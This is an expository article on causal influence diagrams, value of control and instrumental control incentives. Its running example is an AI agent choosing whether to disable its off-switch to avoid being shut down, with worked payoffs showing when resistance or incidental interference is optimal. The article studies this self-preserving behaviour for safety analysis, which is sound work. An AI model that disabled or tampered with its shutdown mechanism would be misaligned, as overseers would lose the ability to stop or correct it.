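# Value of Control and Instrumental Control Incentives over an Agent's Off-Switch

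## The off-switch as a variable in a decision diagram

Value of control and the instrumental control incentive are two measures of an agent's relation to some part of its environment. Both belong to the theory of causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of cause and effect where some nodes are an agent's decisions and others are its utilities, the quantities it acts to increase. An AI system's off-switch can be a node in such a graph. The reason to include it is the familiar worry that a system may disable its off-switch in order to complete its task. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) illustrates this with a machine sent to fetch coffee, which acquires a subgoal of disabling the switch because it can't bring coffee while it is off.

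The value of control over an off-switch is how much more utility the agent could get if it could set the switch itself. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over the switch if, using only the actions it already has, it can gain utility by influencing the switch. Value of control can be positive without an instrumental control incentive, because an agent may benefit from an outcome it can't bring about. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if none of its moves could cause one. An agent whose switch is in a locked room in another building may be in the same position.

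### Nodes, policies and models

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) sets out the definitions that most later work uses. A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. Decision nodes represent what the agent chooses. Utility nodes have real-number values, and the agent's goal is to maximize their expected sum. All other nodes are chance nodes, called "structure nodes" in the paper. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second, and the arrows never form a loop. Arrows into a decision node mark observations, which are the things the agent knows when it chooses.

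The running example in Carey and colleagues is a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The utility node is the students' test performance. Putting the lecture online affects performance directly and by changing how many students attend. The lecturer knows how many graduate students are in the class and what reviewers thought of a recent paper, so both have arrows into the decision, although the reviews don't help the lecturer make it. Illness among the students affects attendance, but the lecturer cannot know about it in advance, so it has no arrow into the decision.

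A graph of this sort leaves open how strong each influence is. To calculate anything one needs a structural causal influence model, which adds three things to the graph:

- a background variable for every node, standing for whatever the graph leaves out;
- a function for every node except the decision, which fixes the node's value from its parents in the graph and its own background variable;
- a probability distribution over the background variables, which are independent of one another.

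All the randomness is in the background variables, so their values and the decision together determine every other variable. Some treatments, such as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), use conditional probabilities instead of functions. Probabilities are enough to calculate expected utility, but the nested counterfactuals described below require the functions.

The decision node has no function of its own because the agent supplies it. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that takes the agent's observations, and possibly a private source of randomness, and returns a decision. Adding a policy to the model $\mathcal{M}$ gives an ordinary structural causal model, $\mathcal{M}_\pi$, in which the decision also has a function. Each policy therefore has a definite expected utility $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is the sum of the utility nodes. A policy is optimal if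 no other policy has higher expected utility, so more than one policy can be optimal.

Both measures are defined in terms of optimal behaviour, so they predict what an agent will do only to the extent that it is good at achieving its goals. Drawing the diagram does not imply that a program has wishes. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, connect influence diagrams with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had goals and beliefs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, argues that this stance is increasingly useful for AI agents, though it would be misplaced for a calculator.

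### Interventions and nested counterfactuals

An intervention changes the rule that sets a variable's value and leaves all the other rules alone. A hard intervention, written $do(X=x)$, replaces the rule with a constant. If the university makes every student attend, attendance no longer depends on illness or on whether the lecture is online, but test performance still depends on attendance as before. A soft intervention replaces the rule with another that has the same inputs. For example, the university might require only healthy students to attend, so attendance would still depend on illness, but in a different way. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) also calls soft interventions policy interventions. A hard intervention is the special case in which the new rule does not depend on its inputs.

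Soft interventions are more interesting for an off-switch because, unlike a constant setting, they can keep the agent running after one action and shut it down after another.

It also matters whether the agent knows about the intervention before it chooses a policy. In *Causality: a brief introduction*, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who can change how he waters his lawn in response to an intervention on the grass only if someone tells him about it first. Value of control allows the agent to re-plan around its new control, while the nested counterfactual underlying the instrumental control incentive keeps the policy fixed.

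A nested counterfactual mixes two hypothetical worlds. It is the utility the agent would get if one variable took the value it has under a different decision, while everything else followed the actual decision. Formally, take a variable $X$, an alternative decision $d$, and some setting $\varepsilon$ of the background variables. First work out $x = X_d(\varepsilon)$, the value that $X$ would have had under $d$. Then go back to the actual decision, force $X$ to that value, and read off the utility:

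$$\mathcal{U}_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}_x(\varepsilon), \quad \text{where } x = X_d(\varepsilon).$$

Suppose students score 60 on the test, plus 20 if they attend the lecture and plus 10 if it is online, and that they attend exactly when it is not online. Keeping the lecture offline gives 80 and putting it online gives 70. Now suppose the lecture is offline, but attendance is what it would have been had the lecture been online. Students neither attend nor have the recording, so they score 60. Neither of the lecturer's two options would produce this result, but the 20-point difference between it and 80 measures the part of the decision's effect that goes through attendance, excluding the direct benefit of the recording. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the same construction as giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through the chosen variable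 and one that affects it in every other way.

The two worlds share their background variables, so the same students catch the same flu in both. Comparing them requires the functions, since probabilities alone do not determine what would have happened to the same class under the other decision. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, notes that critics object to such "cross-world" quantities because identifying them takes assumptions that no experiment could test. This difficulty does not arise for an analyst who has written down the model, but it would for someone trying to estimate such a quantity from data.

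### An agent that can work or disable its switch

The example used from here on has one decision, $D$, in which the agent either gets on with its work or disables its off-switch first. Let $S=1$ if the agent keeps running to the end and $S=0$ if it is shut down. The agent is shut down with probability $p = 0.4$ if it leaves the switch alone, and never if it disables it. Running to the end is worth $v = 10$ and being shut down is worth 0. Disabling the switch subtracts $c$ from the agent's payoff, which might stand for lost time, effort or a penalty.

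| Choice | Switch | Probability | Reward | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| work | $S=1$ | 0.6 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| work | $S=0$ | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| disable | $S=1$ | 1 | 10 | $-c$ | $10-c$ |

Reward and cost are separate utility nodes. The graph's only arrows are $D \to S$, $S \to$ reward, and $D \to$ cost. No arrow enters $D$, so the agent observes nothing before it chooses. Merging the two utility nodes would leave every total in the table unchanged, but keeping them separate shows that the decision affects the reward through the switch and the cost directly.

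To turn this into a structural causal influence model, let a background variable $B$ equal 1 with probability 0.4, where $B=1$ means that a working agent would be shut down. Then $S=0$ if the agent works and $B=1$, and $S=1$ otherwise. The human's instruction to stop, $H$, does not have its own node yet, so $B$ includes it along with every other possible reason for shutdown.

Working has an expected utility of $0.6 \times 10 = 6$, and disabling has $10 - c$. The optimal policy is therefore to disable when $c < 4$ and to work when $c > 4$, and both are optimal when $c = 4$. In general, the threshold is $pv$, where $p$ is the probability of shutdown and $v$ is the utility lost if shutdown occurs.

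*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a similar set-up from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which an agent can press a shutdown button, leave it alone, or prevent anyone from pressing it. One of Thornley's principles is that the agent cares only about the prospects that result, not about whether it has tampered with the button, which here means $c=0$. By the resulting theorem, an agent that prefers its prospects with the button unpressed will reliably prevent the pressing. When $c$ is positive, this conclusion no longer follows. At $c=5$, the agent works even though it has as much to lose from shutdown as it does at $c=0$.

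Resistance means choosing an action because it lowers the chance of shutdown. When $c$ is 1, the agent in the example resists, because disabling the switch is worse in every respect except that it keeps the agent running. Incidental interference means lowering the chance of shutdown only as a by-product. To get this in the example, suppose the agent receives its 10 whether or not it runs to the end, which removes the arrow from $S$ to the reward. Suppose also that disabling the switch adds 1 to the agent's payoff instead of reducing it, perhaps because the switch draws power. Disabling now yields 11 and working yields 10, so the agent disables the switch. The chance of shutdown still falls from 0.4 to 0, but that is not why the agent chose to disable it.

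The off-switch fails the overseer in both cases, so incidental interference is harmful too. The remedies differ, though, since a switch that draws no power would prevent the second agent's interference but not the first's. Carey's thesis makes the same distinction for influence in general, between influence that is instrumental in gaining utility and influence that is a side-effect. In a case like this one, observing the agent's behavior isn't enough to tell the two apart. That requires an explanation of why the action was the better option, which the diagram is meant to provide.

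### Why the arrows have to be causal

The diagram can do this only if its arrows stand for real causes. Correlations are not enough, as a clinic example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows. Patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 1 to everyone below 0.8 and treatment 0 to everyone older. Patients recover on treatment 0 if they are below 0.4, and on treatment 1 only if they are below some lower age, say 0.2. In the clinic's records, 25 per cent of the patients on treatment 1 recover and none of those on treatment 0 do. Yet treatment 0 would cure 40 per cent of patients if everyone received it, compared with 20 per cent for treatment 1.

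Incentives have the same problem, and Everitt and colleagues devote an appendix to it. The appendix compares two diagrams, for which Carey writes out the functions, calling the middle variable $W$. The decision $D$ is 0 or 1, and in both diagrams $W$ copies it. In the first, utility is $W + D$, with arrows into it from both $W$ and $D$. In the second, utility is $2D$, and no arrow leads from $W$ to utility. In both models, choosing 0 yields $W=0$ and a utility of 0, and choosing 1 yields $W=1$ and a utility of 2, so observing the agent can't distinguish them, whatever policy it follows. But if the agent chooses 1 while someone holds $W$ at 0, utility drops to 1 in the first model and stays at 2 in the second, because only in the first does part of the agent's payoff pass through $W$.

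According to the appendix, $W$ in the first diagram also has positive value of control. This is true for some choices of functions on that graph, but not for the functions given here if $W$ can only be 0 or 1, because the agent already gets the maximum utility of 2 without controlling $W$. A second pair of diagrams in the same appendix illustrates the point about control more clearly. Utility is again $W + D$, but $W$ is now random, and another variable $Y$ always equals $W$. If $Y$ is a coin flip that determines $W$, an agent that could set $Y$ would raise its expected utility from 1.5 to 2. If $W$ is the coin flip and $Y$ copies it, setting $Y$ gains nothing, although the joint probabilities are again the same.

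The ordinary influence diagrams that decision analysts have long used allow the wrong member of either pair. They must correctly represent the effects of the agent's decision, but an arrow between two other variables may represent only a correlation. This is enough for finding the best decision, which was their original purpose.

The probabilities in the off-switch example also fit a different causal structure, in which an indicator lamp replaces the switch. The lamp, $S$, lights up when the task is complete, and completion produces the reward. A working agent completes the task with probability 0.6, and an agent that takes the other, costlier option completes it for certain. Every combination of choice, $S$, reward and cost is exactly as likely as it was in the table, but $S$ now has no influence on the reward, so an agent with full control over the lamp would be no better off. Telling a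 switch from a lamp requires intervening on it or knowing how it was built. Everitt and colleagues observe that designers often have this knowledge, since many of the causal relationships follow directly from their own choices about the agent and its objective.

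## Value of control: what the agent would gain by setting the switch

Decision analysts studied the value of control long before anyone applied the idea to AI systems, because it helped their clients see which uncertainties might be worth trying to change. Howard (1971), in *Proximal Decision Analysis*, called it the value of wizardry and approximated it by changing uncertain variables into decision variables. Shachter (1986), in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams*, gave an algorithm that finds the optimal policy directly from the diagram. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues credit Shachter's paper with introducing value of control, although Howard's wizardry looks like the same idea under an earlier name.

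*Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (Shachter and Heckerman, 2010) uses a definition from a 1990 chapter by James Matheson, in which value of control is the highest fee a decision-maker should pay an imaginary wizard for the best possible control over an uncertain variable. To find it, one solves the decision problem with and without the wizard and subtracts the second value from the first. For most people this difference only approximates the right fee, because paying it makes them poorer and could change which gambles they will accept. Shachter and Heckerman assume attitudes to risk for which this doesn't happen.

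*The Value of Information and Control*, a textbook chapter on artint.info, gives an example in which an agent decides whether to check for smoke and whether to call for help, knowing that someone may have tampered with the fire alarm. The agent's best policy has an expected utility of −22.6. If the agent could also decide whether tampering occurs, its expected utility would rise to −20.7. The value of control is therefore 1.9, and security guards who prevent tampering are worth at most that many units of utility. The value of information is the corresponding gain from observing a variable, and a sensor that only detects tampering is worth at most 1.7.

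A decision analyst's client uses the value of control to decide what to pay for. The overseer of an AI agent can use the same calculation to learn which parts of the world the agent would be better off controlling, perhaps in order to protect them. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues proposed using influence diagrams in this way, and listed shutdown signals among the things that safety researchers worry an agent might tamper with.

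### The definition, applied to the switch

For an off-switch $S$, value of control is

$$\text{VoC}(S) = \max_{\pi,\, g^S} \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}_{g^S}] - \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}].$$

The second term is the expected utility of an optimal policy in the unmodified model. In the first term, the agent chooses both a policy $\pi$ and a soft intervention $g^S$, which is a new rule for how the switch gets its value. The new rule may depend only on the switch's parents in the graph and its own background variable. Everitt and colleagues define only positive value of control, which means that the first term exceeds the second. Value of control can't be negative, because the agent can keep the old rule.

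In the example from the previous section, the switch depends on the agent's decision, to work or to disable, and on the background variable $B$. Leaving $B$ aside, there are four possible rules. The switch could keep the agent running whatever it does, only if it works, only if it disables, or never. Under either of the rules that keep a working agent running, the agent can work and get 10. No rule can do better, even one that uses $B$, because 10 is the highest total in the payoff table as long as disabling has no negative cost. The first term is therefore 10. Without control, the agent gets 6 by working or $10-c$ by disabling, so

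$$\text{VoC}(S) = 10 - \max(6,\, 10-c) = \min(c,\, 4).$$

With a shutdown probability of $p$ and a loss of $v$ from shutdown, this becomes $\min(c, pv)$.

| Switch | Best without control | Best with control | Value of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c=0$ | 10 (disable) | 10 | 0 |
| $c=1$ | 9 (disable) | 10 | 1 |
| $c=6$ | 6 (work) | 10 | 4 |
| out of the agent's reach | 6 (work) | 10 | 4 |

Value of control counts only the control that the agent does not already have, so it is lowest for the switch that is easiest to disable. In every row, removing the risk of shutdown at no cost would raise the agent's expected utility from 6 to 10. The rows differ in how much of this gain of 4 the agent can secure for itself. When $c=0$, it can secure all of it, so the value of control is 0. When $c=1$, it can secure 3, and the value of control is the remaining 1, which is the cost of disabling the switch.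 When $c=6$, disabling the switch costs more than it gains, so the value of control is the whole 4, just as it would be if the switch were in a locked room.

The formula also implies that making the switch harder to disable stops affecting the value of control beyond a certain point. Raising $c$ from 1 to 3 raises the value from 1 to 3, but raising it from 6 to 600 changes nothing. At $c = 6$ the agent already accepts the risk of shutdown instead of disabling the switch, and removing that risk is worth 4 regardless of $c$.

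The wizard's control is unrealistic because it affects everything else only through the switch. Shachter and Heckerman illustrate what can go wrong when control has side effects with the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for wealth and gets it through the death of his son. Disabling the switch is also imperfect control, since it keeps the agent running but subtracts $c$. Matheson and Matheson (2005), in *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations*, call the idealization "purity" and use "quality", on a scale from 0 to 1, for how close an intervention comes to perfect control. They warn that perfect control may be very valuable even when slightly imperfect control is worth little.

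Suppose a device would reduce the agent's chance of being shut down while working from 0.4 to 0.1. With the device, working would yield 9. If $c=1$, the agent can already get 9 by disabling the switch, so the device is worth nothing to it, although perfect control would be worth 1. If $c=6$, the device is worth 3.

### Choosing a rule and forcing a value

A simpler measure of the benefit of control is how much the agent gains if the variable takes its best single value, regardless of anything else. Shachter and Heckerman call this the value of Do, after the notation $do(X=x)$ for a hard intervention. It is never greater than the value of control because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, a constant is one of the rules the agent could have chosen.

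The value of Do and the value of control differ most clearly when a variable serves to carry information. In Shachter and Heckerman's example, a company chooses how much stock to hold after seeing a forecast of demand. Forcing the forecast to read "highest demand" wouldn't help, because the company would learn nothing from it about real demand, so the value of Do is zero. With control, the company can instead choose how the forecast depends on demand. If the forecast has at least as many possible values as demand does, the best rule makes it a perfect prediction, and the value of control equals the value of knowing demand in advance.

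Forcing a variable to take a value can lower an agent's expected utility. In the fire-alarm problem, an agent that could make or prevent smoke without knowing whether there was a fire would have an expected utility of −23.2, worse than the −22.6 it started with, because smoke would no longer be a sign of fire. If the agent could make smoke depend on fire, its expected utility would rise to −2.0. A sensible decision-maker would decline the first kind of control, so that control would be worth nothing to it. This is why, according to artint.info, one has to be explicit about what information is available when controlling a variable.

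Shachter and Heckerman distinguish both quantities from the value of revelation, which is the benefit of learning that a variable has taken its best value. In their example, being able to choose to pay no income tax is clearly good, but learning that you will pay none may mean that you have lost your job. News of an agent's survival could be misleading in the same way. If overseers stop only agents doing interesting work, learning that nobody will press the switch suggests that the agent's work is not interesting.

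Shachter and Heckerman prove that the values of Do and control are equal if the variable has no parents, or if its parents give no further information about utility once the variable is known. The switch meets neither condition, because its parent, the decision, also affects the cost directly. The two values are still equal in the example because keeping the agent running is best for the agent in every case, so no rule for setting the switch does better than a constant one.

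That would change if the agent were sometimes better off being stopped. Suppose $c=6$ and the agent has a fault with probability 0.2, unrelated to $B$. Running to the end is worth −10 with the fault and 10 without it, and shutdown is still worth 0. The switch receives a signal about the fault but does not currently respond to it. Working then has an expected utility of $0.6 \times (0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 10) = 3.6$, and disabling has 0. Forcing the switch to stay on would give 6, so the value of Do is 2.4. The best rule keeps the agent running unless it has the fault, which gives 8, so value of control is 4.4. An agent with full control over this off-switch would keep it working but make it respond only to faults. A positive value of control shows that the agent would benefit from setting the switch, but the best setting may not be permanently "on".

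### Reading value of control off the graph

Calculating value of control requires all the model's probabilities and utilities, and the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs. But the graph alone can sometimes show that the value is zero. If no directed path (a chain of arrows all pointing the same way) leads from a variable to a utility node, the variable can't affect utility, so controlling it is worthless. Everitt and colleagues trace this condition back to Shachter's 1986 paper. Some variables are worthless even though they have such a path, because the path reaches utility only through an observation that the agent has no reason to use.

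Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a person's fitness. The best intake depends on how active the person is. The system can't observe activity directly, but it receives a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance calculated from that count. The estimate adds no information to the step count, so a well-designed system can ignore it. There is still a directed path from the estimate to fitness, because the estimate is an input to the recommendation, which affects fitness.

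The minimal reduction of a diagram, which the 2019 paper calls the reduced graph, is what remains after removing the arrows from all such observations into the decision. The formal test for whether an observation $X$ is one of them, or "nonrequisite", is

$$X \perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid (\mathbf{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\},$$

where $\mathbf{U}^D$ is the set of utility nodes downstream of the decision $D$, and $\mathbf{Pa}^D$ is the set of everything the agent observes. The symbol $\perp$ stands for d-separation, a property of the graph which guarantees that $X$ carries no information about those utilities once the agent knows its other observations and its own choice.

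$X$ is d-separated from the utility nodes, and therefore nonrequisite, if every route between them is blocked. A route can follow arrows in either direction. If two arrows on the route point into a node, that node blocks the route unless it or one of its descendants is known. Any other node on the route blocks it only if the node is known. The route from the distance estimate through the step count and activity to fitness is blocked at the step count, which the system knows. The route from the step count through activity to fitness is open because activity is unknown.

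By Everitt and colleagues' criterion, a diagram admits positive value of control for a variable if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from the variable to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one choice of functions and probabilities for that graph makes the value positive. In the fitness example, the distance estimate does not meet the criterion. Activity meets it because it affects fitness directly, and the tracker's firmware meets it because better firmware would make the step count more accurate and so improve the recommendation. The off-switch also meets it because it has an arrow to the reward. The agent in the off-switch example observes nothing, so the reduction removes no arrows. If the agent received its reward whether or not it ran to the end, the arrow from the switch to the reward would be missing, and value of control over the switch would be zero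 for any $p$ and $c$.

One half of the claim is soundness, meaning that a variable without such a path never has positive value of control. Intuitively, controlling the variable could only change things that an optimal agent doesn't need to look at. One possible loophole is that an agent with control over a useless observation might make it useful and then start to use it. The proof rules this out as follows.

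1. Suppose the minimal reduction has no directed path from $X$ to utility, and give $X$ any new rule $g^X$. The agent now faces an ordinary decision problem, in which $g^X$ is simply the way $X$ works.
2. The new rule uses the same inputs as the old one, so the graph is unchanged, and so is the list of nonrequisite observations. The new problem therefore has an optimal policy, $\tilde\pi$, that ignores all of them.
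3. When the agent follows $\tilde\pi$, the arrows missing from the minimal reduction have no effect. Nothing then connects $X$ to utility, so putting the old rule back leaves expected utility the same.
4. This means that $\tilde\pi$ does as well in the original problem, without control, as it did with control. The best policy in the original problem must do at least as well as $\tilde\pi$, so control over $X$ gains nothing.

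Step 2 relies on a separate result, that some optimal policy ignores all the nonrequisite observations. We can construct one from any optimal policy by having the agent act as if each of these observations had a fixed value. The agent loses nothing, because the observations carry no further information about the utilities it can affect. It can safely ignore all of them at once because d-separation does not classify two observations as nonrequisite when each is redundant only because the other is there. Two separate readings of the same hidden quantity, for instance, would both count as requisite.

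The other half of the claim, completeness, is that whenever the minimal reduction has a directed path from $X$ to utility, some model with that graph gives $X$ positive value of control. If the path avoids the decision, let $X$ be 0 and let each later node on the path copy the one before it. Setting $X$ to 1 then adds 1 to utility.

If the path goes through the decision, control can help only by improving the agent's information. In a simple version of the construction, a hidden coin $W$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the agent sees the product $X \cdot W$, and its utility is $D \cdot W$, where $D$ can be $1$ or $-1$. If $X$ is normally $0$, the agent always sees $0$, and its expected utility is $0$ whatever it chooses. If it could set $X$ to $1$, it would see the coin, choose $D = W$, and get a utility of $1$ every time.

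Because the criterion is complete, any stricter test based only on the graph would wrongly rule out value of control for some variable in some model. But the criterion does not measure how large the value is, and a variable that meets it can still have no value of control in a particular model, as happens with the off-switch when $c=0$. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the graph can overestimate incentives in this way. They suspect that such cases are rare, by analogy with Christopher Meek's 1995 result that variables connected in a graph are statistically dependent under almost all probability distributions.

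The off-switch fits this suspicion, because the value of control is zero at $c=0$ only if disabling the switch always works. If a disabled switch still shuts the agent down with a small probability $q$, the value of control becomes $\min(c+qv,\, pv)$. With $c=0$ and $q=0.01$, that is 0.1, small but positive.

### "Intervention incentives" and the chess program

The 2019 paper used the term "intervention incentive" for a positive value of control. Everitt and colleagues considered "control incentive" but thought it suggested something the agent could bring about within the model, whereas an intervention can come from outside. They also wanted the word "incentive" to be predictive of behaviour. For a variable downstream of the agent's decision, they took an intervention incentive to suggest that the agent may try to control the variable to gain utility. If the model is literally correct, the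 agent can do nothing about any other variable, just as people may wish gravity were weaker but cannot change it.

One of the paper's applications depends on distinguishing the incentive to control something from the ability to control it. A question-answering system earns reward when its answers turn out to be correct. Since people act on the answers, the system could benefit from making a self-fulfilling prophecy, such as predicting a bankruptcy that the prediction then causes. Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy called the counterfactual oracle, which flips a biased coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is zero whatever happens. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system earns reward if it matches what later turns out to be true. The system would still benefit from controlling the world on tails, so the intervention incentive remains, but it can't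 do so through an answer nobody reads.

Carey and colleagues objected that the name "intervention incentive" implies something about how an agent will behave. By the 2019 definition, the chess program described earlier has an intervention incentive on its opponent's resignation, even if none of its moves could bring that about. They concluded that intervention incentives overstate the incentives that shape what an agent does. Everitt and colleagues later found the same problem when they applied the criterion to a system that recommends posts to users. Every variable in the diagram except the decision admits positive value of control, including the opinions users held before the system showed them anything.

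This is an objection only to calling the quantity an incentive. The 2019 paper had already noted that valuing control over something need not predict behaviour within the model, and the 2021 paper went back to the older name, value of control. There is also some reason to care about control that an agent appears to lack, because a diagram is only an approximation and a missing arrow may just mean that the designer overlooked a route. Everitt and colleagues mention that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make it run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to give itself reward without finishing the game. For the switch in the locked room, a value of 4 is what the agent would gain if the room turned out to be unlocked.

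Carey and colleagues replaced the intervention incentive with a "control incentive", later renamed the instrumental control incentive, to predict what an agent will do with the actions it has. Its graphical criterion requires a directed path from the decision through the variable to utility. There is no such path through the opponent's resignation if none of the program's moves can affect it, or through a switch that the agent can't affect.

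## Instrumental control incentive: whether the agent's choice pays off through the switch

For value of control, we imagine a wizard handing the switch to the agent. For an instrumental control incentive, the agent has only its own decision, and it has the incentive if that decision can affect its utility by changing the switch. Carey and colleagues split this condition into two questions, which they illustrate with a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online.

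The first question is whether the lecturer would want to control a variable if magic made it possible. The lecturer would want to control student illness, because healthier students attend more and do better on the test. Formally, some value $x$ makes $\mathcal{U}_x$ larger than $\mathcal{U}$. The second question is whether the lecturer's decision can change the variable. It can't change who falls ill, so illness has the same value $X_d = X$ under every decision $d$. But the lecturer would also like to control attendance, and can do so by keeping the lecture offline.

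Both answers are yes for the off-switch in the running example. When $B=1$, a working agent gets $S=0$ and an agent that disables the switch gets $S=1$, so the decision changes the switch. Running to the end is also worth 10 more than shutdown, whatever the agent chose. The nested counterfactual $\mathcal{U}_{S_d}$ combines these effects by giving the switch the value it would have under the alternative decision $d$. The reward depends on that value, while the cost still depends on the agent's actual decision.

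### The definition and its two wordings

By the definition that Everitt and colleagues give, an agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable $X$, in a decision context $\mathbf{o}$, if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathbf{o}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{o}].$$

The context is the set of values the agent has observed. The off-switch agent observes nothing, so its context is empty. The left-hand side is the agent's expected utility when it behaves optimally. The right-hand side is the expected utility of the same behaviour if $X$ took the value it would have had under $d$.

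The 2021 formula doesn't specify $d$, but it makes sense only if $d$ stands for some alternative decision. It can't be a claim about every $d$, because if the agent is certain to choose $d^*$ in some context, then $X_{d^*}$ is just the value $X$ already has, and the two sides are equal when $d = d^*$. The 2020 version, by Carey and colleagues, is more explicit. It requires that, for every optimal policy, there is some context with positive probability and some alternative decision $d$ for which the two sides differ.

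This leaves open whether the same $d$ has to work for every optimal policy. In the off-switch example, this matters only at $c=4$, where working and disabling both yield 6. For the policy of working, the alternative is to disable, and the nested counterfactual is 10. For the policy of disabling, the alternative is to work, and the nested counterfactual is 2. Each policy passes the test with its own alternative, so there is an incentive under the 2020 wording. No single $d$ works for both policies, so there would be no incentive if $d$ were fixed in advance. The examples below use the 2020 wording, which seems more sensible because the switch matters to the agent just as much at $c=4$ as at 3.9 or 4.1.

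The 2021 definition also requires a single context in which every optimal policy passes the test, whereas the 2020 definition lets the context vary from policy to policy. This difference does not matter when the agent makes only one decision. If every context had an optimal policy that failed the test there, the agent could follow, in each context, the policy that fails there. The combined policy would be optimal and would fail the test in every context.

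### The incentive in the off-switch example

At $c=1$ the agent disables the switch and gets 9. If it had chosen to work instead, the switch would have shut it down whenever $B=1$, which happens in 40 per cent of cases. Combining the agent's actual choice with how the switch would have behaved under that alternative gives −1 in those cases, because the agent loses the reward and 1 is still deducted for disabling, and 9 in the rest. The average is $0.6 \times 9 - 0.4 \times 1 = 5$. Since this differs from 9, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over the switch.

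At $c=6$ the agent works and gets 6. If it had disabled the switch, it would always have run to the end. An agent that works with the switch already disabled gets 10, because it doesn't incur the cost of disabling it. Since 10 differs from 6, there is an instrumental control incentive here too, even though the agent leaves the switch alone.

| Switch | Optimal choice | Expected utility | With the switch as under the other choice | Incentive |
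|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c=0$ | disable | 10 | 6 | yes |
| $c=1$ | disable | 9 | 5 | yes |
| $c=6$ | work | 6 | 10 | yes |
| out of the agent's reach | work | 6 | 6 | no |

When $c=0$, the agent has an instrumental control incentive even though its value of control is zero. When the switch is in a locked room, trying to disable it does not change $S$, so the nested counterfactual equals the agent's ordinary utility and the agent has no instrumental control incentive.

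### Two copies of the decision

Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious how to test whether an agent wants to control a variable it can already influence, because giving it full control would only measure the value of control again. Their test uses the two copies of the decision described earlier. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if the copy that acts only through that variable affects utility.

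In the off-switch example, one copy sets the switch and the other determines the cost. The expected utilities are:

| | Cost as if working | Cost as if disabling |
|---|---|---|
| **Switch as if working** | 6 | $6-c$ |
| **Switch as if disabling** | 10 | $10-c$ |

The real agent makes one choice for both copies, so it can reach only the top-left and bottom-right cells, and it takes whichever is higher. The incentive is present if moving from that cell to the other cell in its column changes expected utility. In either column, the move changes it by 4. If the switch were out of reach, or if the reward didn't depend on it, the two rows would be identical.

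This copy of the decision is less powerful than the wizard because it can give the switch only the values that working or disabling would produce. For the agent that may have a fault, the best this copy can do is keep a working agent running in every case, which yields 6. The wizard could reach 8 by making the switch respond to the fault.

### The natural indirect effect

The same quantity appears in mediation analysis, which studies how much of a treatment's effect passes through some intermediate variable, called the mediator. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may have its own effect on the disease. To find the effect that passes through aspirin, one withholds the drug from a patient and gives them as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug. Any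 change in their condition is then due to the aspirin. Pearl calls the average change the natural indirect effect. With the agent's decision as the treatment and the off-switch as the mediator, it is

$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_{d^*,\,S_d}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_{d^*}],$$

where $d^*$ is the actual decision and $d$ the alternative. An instrumental control incentive exists when every optimal policy has a natural indirect effect other than zero, for some alternative decision in some context.

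Pearl needed the nested counterfactual because there is no simpler way to isolate an indirect effect. Holding the amount of aspirin constant reveals the drug's direct effect. But if the drug acts directly on the disease, holding another variable constant cannot block that effect and leave only the effect through aspirin.

The size of the effect can depend on the starting point. Pearl starts from the untreated patient and changes the mediator to its treated value. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025) starts from the treated patient and measures the loss when the mediator returns to its untreated value. The incentive always starts from the agent's optimal choice, which is to disable the switch at $c=1$ and to work at $c=6$. Both starting points give an effect of size 4 in the running example because the reward and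 the cost add together.

They can differ if the treatment and the mediator interact. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing, giving it to this patient without the drug has no effect, but taking it away during treatment prevents recovery.

The same can happen with an off-switch. Suppose the agent can either sit idle, which gives it 0 utility whether or not it stays on, or disable the switch and then work. If disabling the switch lowers its utility by 1, the agent disables it and gets 9. It would get only 5 if it made the same choice but the switch stayed as it is under idling, so it has an instrumental control incentive. If disabling the switch lowers its utility by 12, the agent sits idle and gets 0, and would still get 0 if the switch were disabled. It has no incentive, even though its decision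 can change the switch and the switch would affect its utility if it worked. Answering yes to both of Carey and colleagues' questions is therefore not enough to establish an incentive, because the switch must also affect the agent's utility given what the agent actually does.

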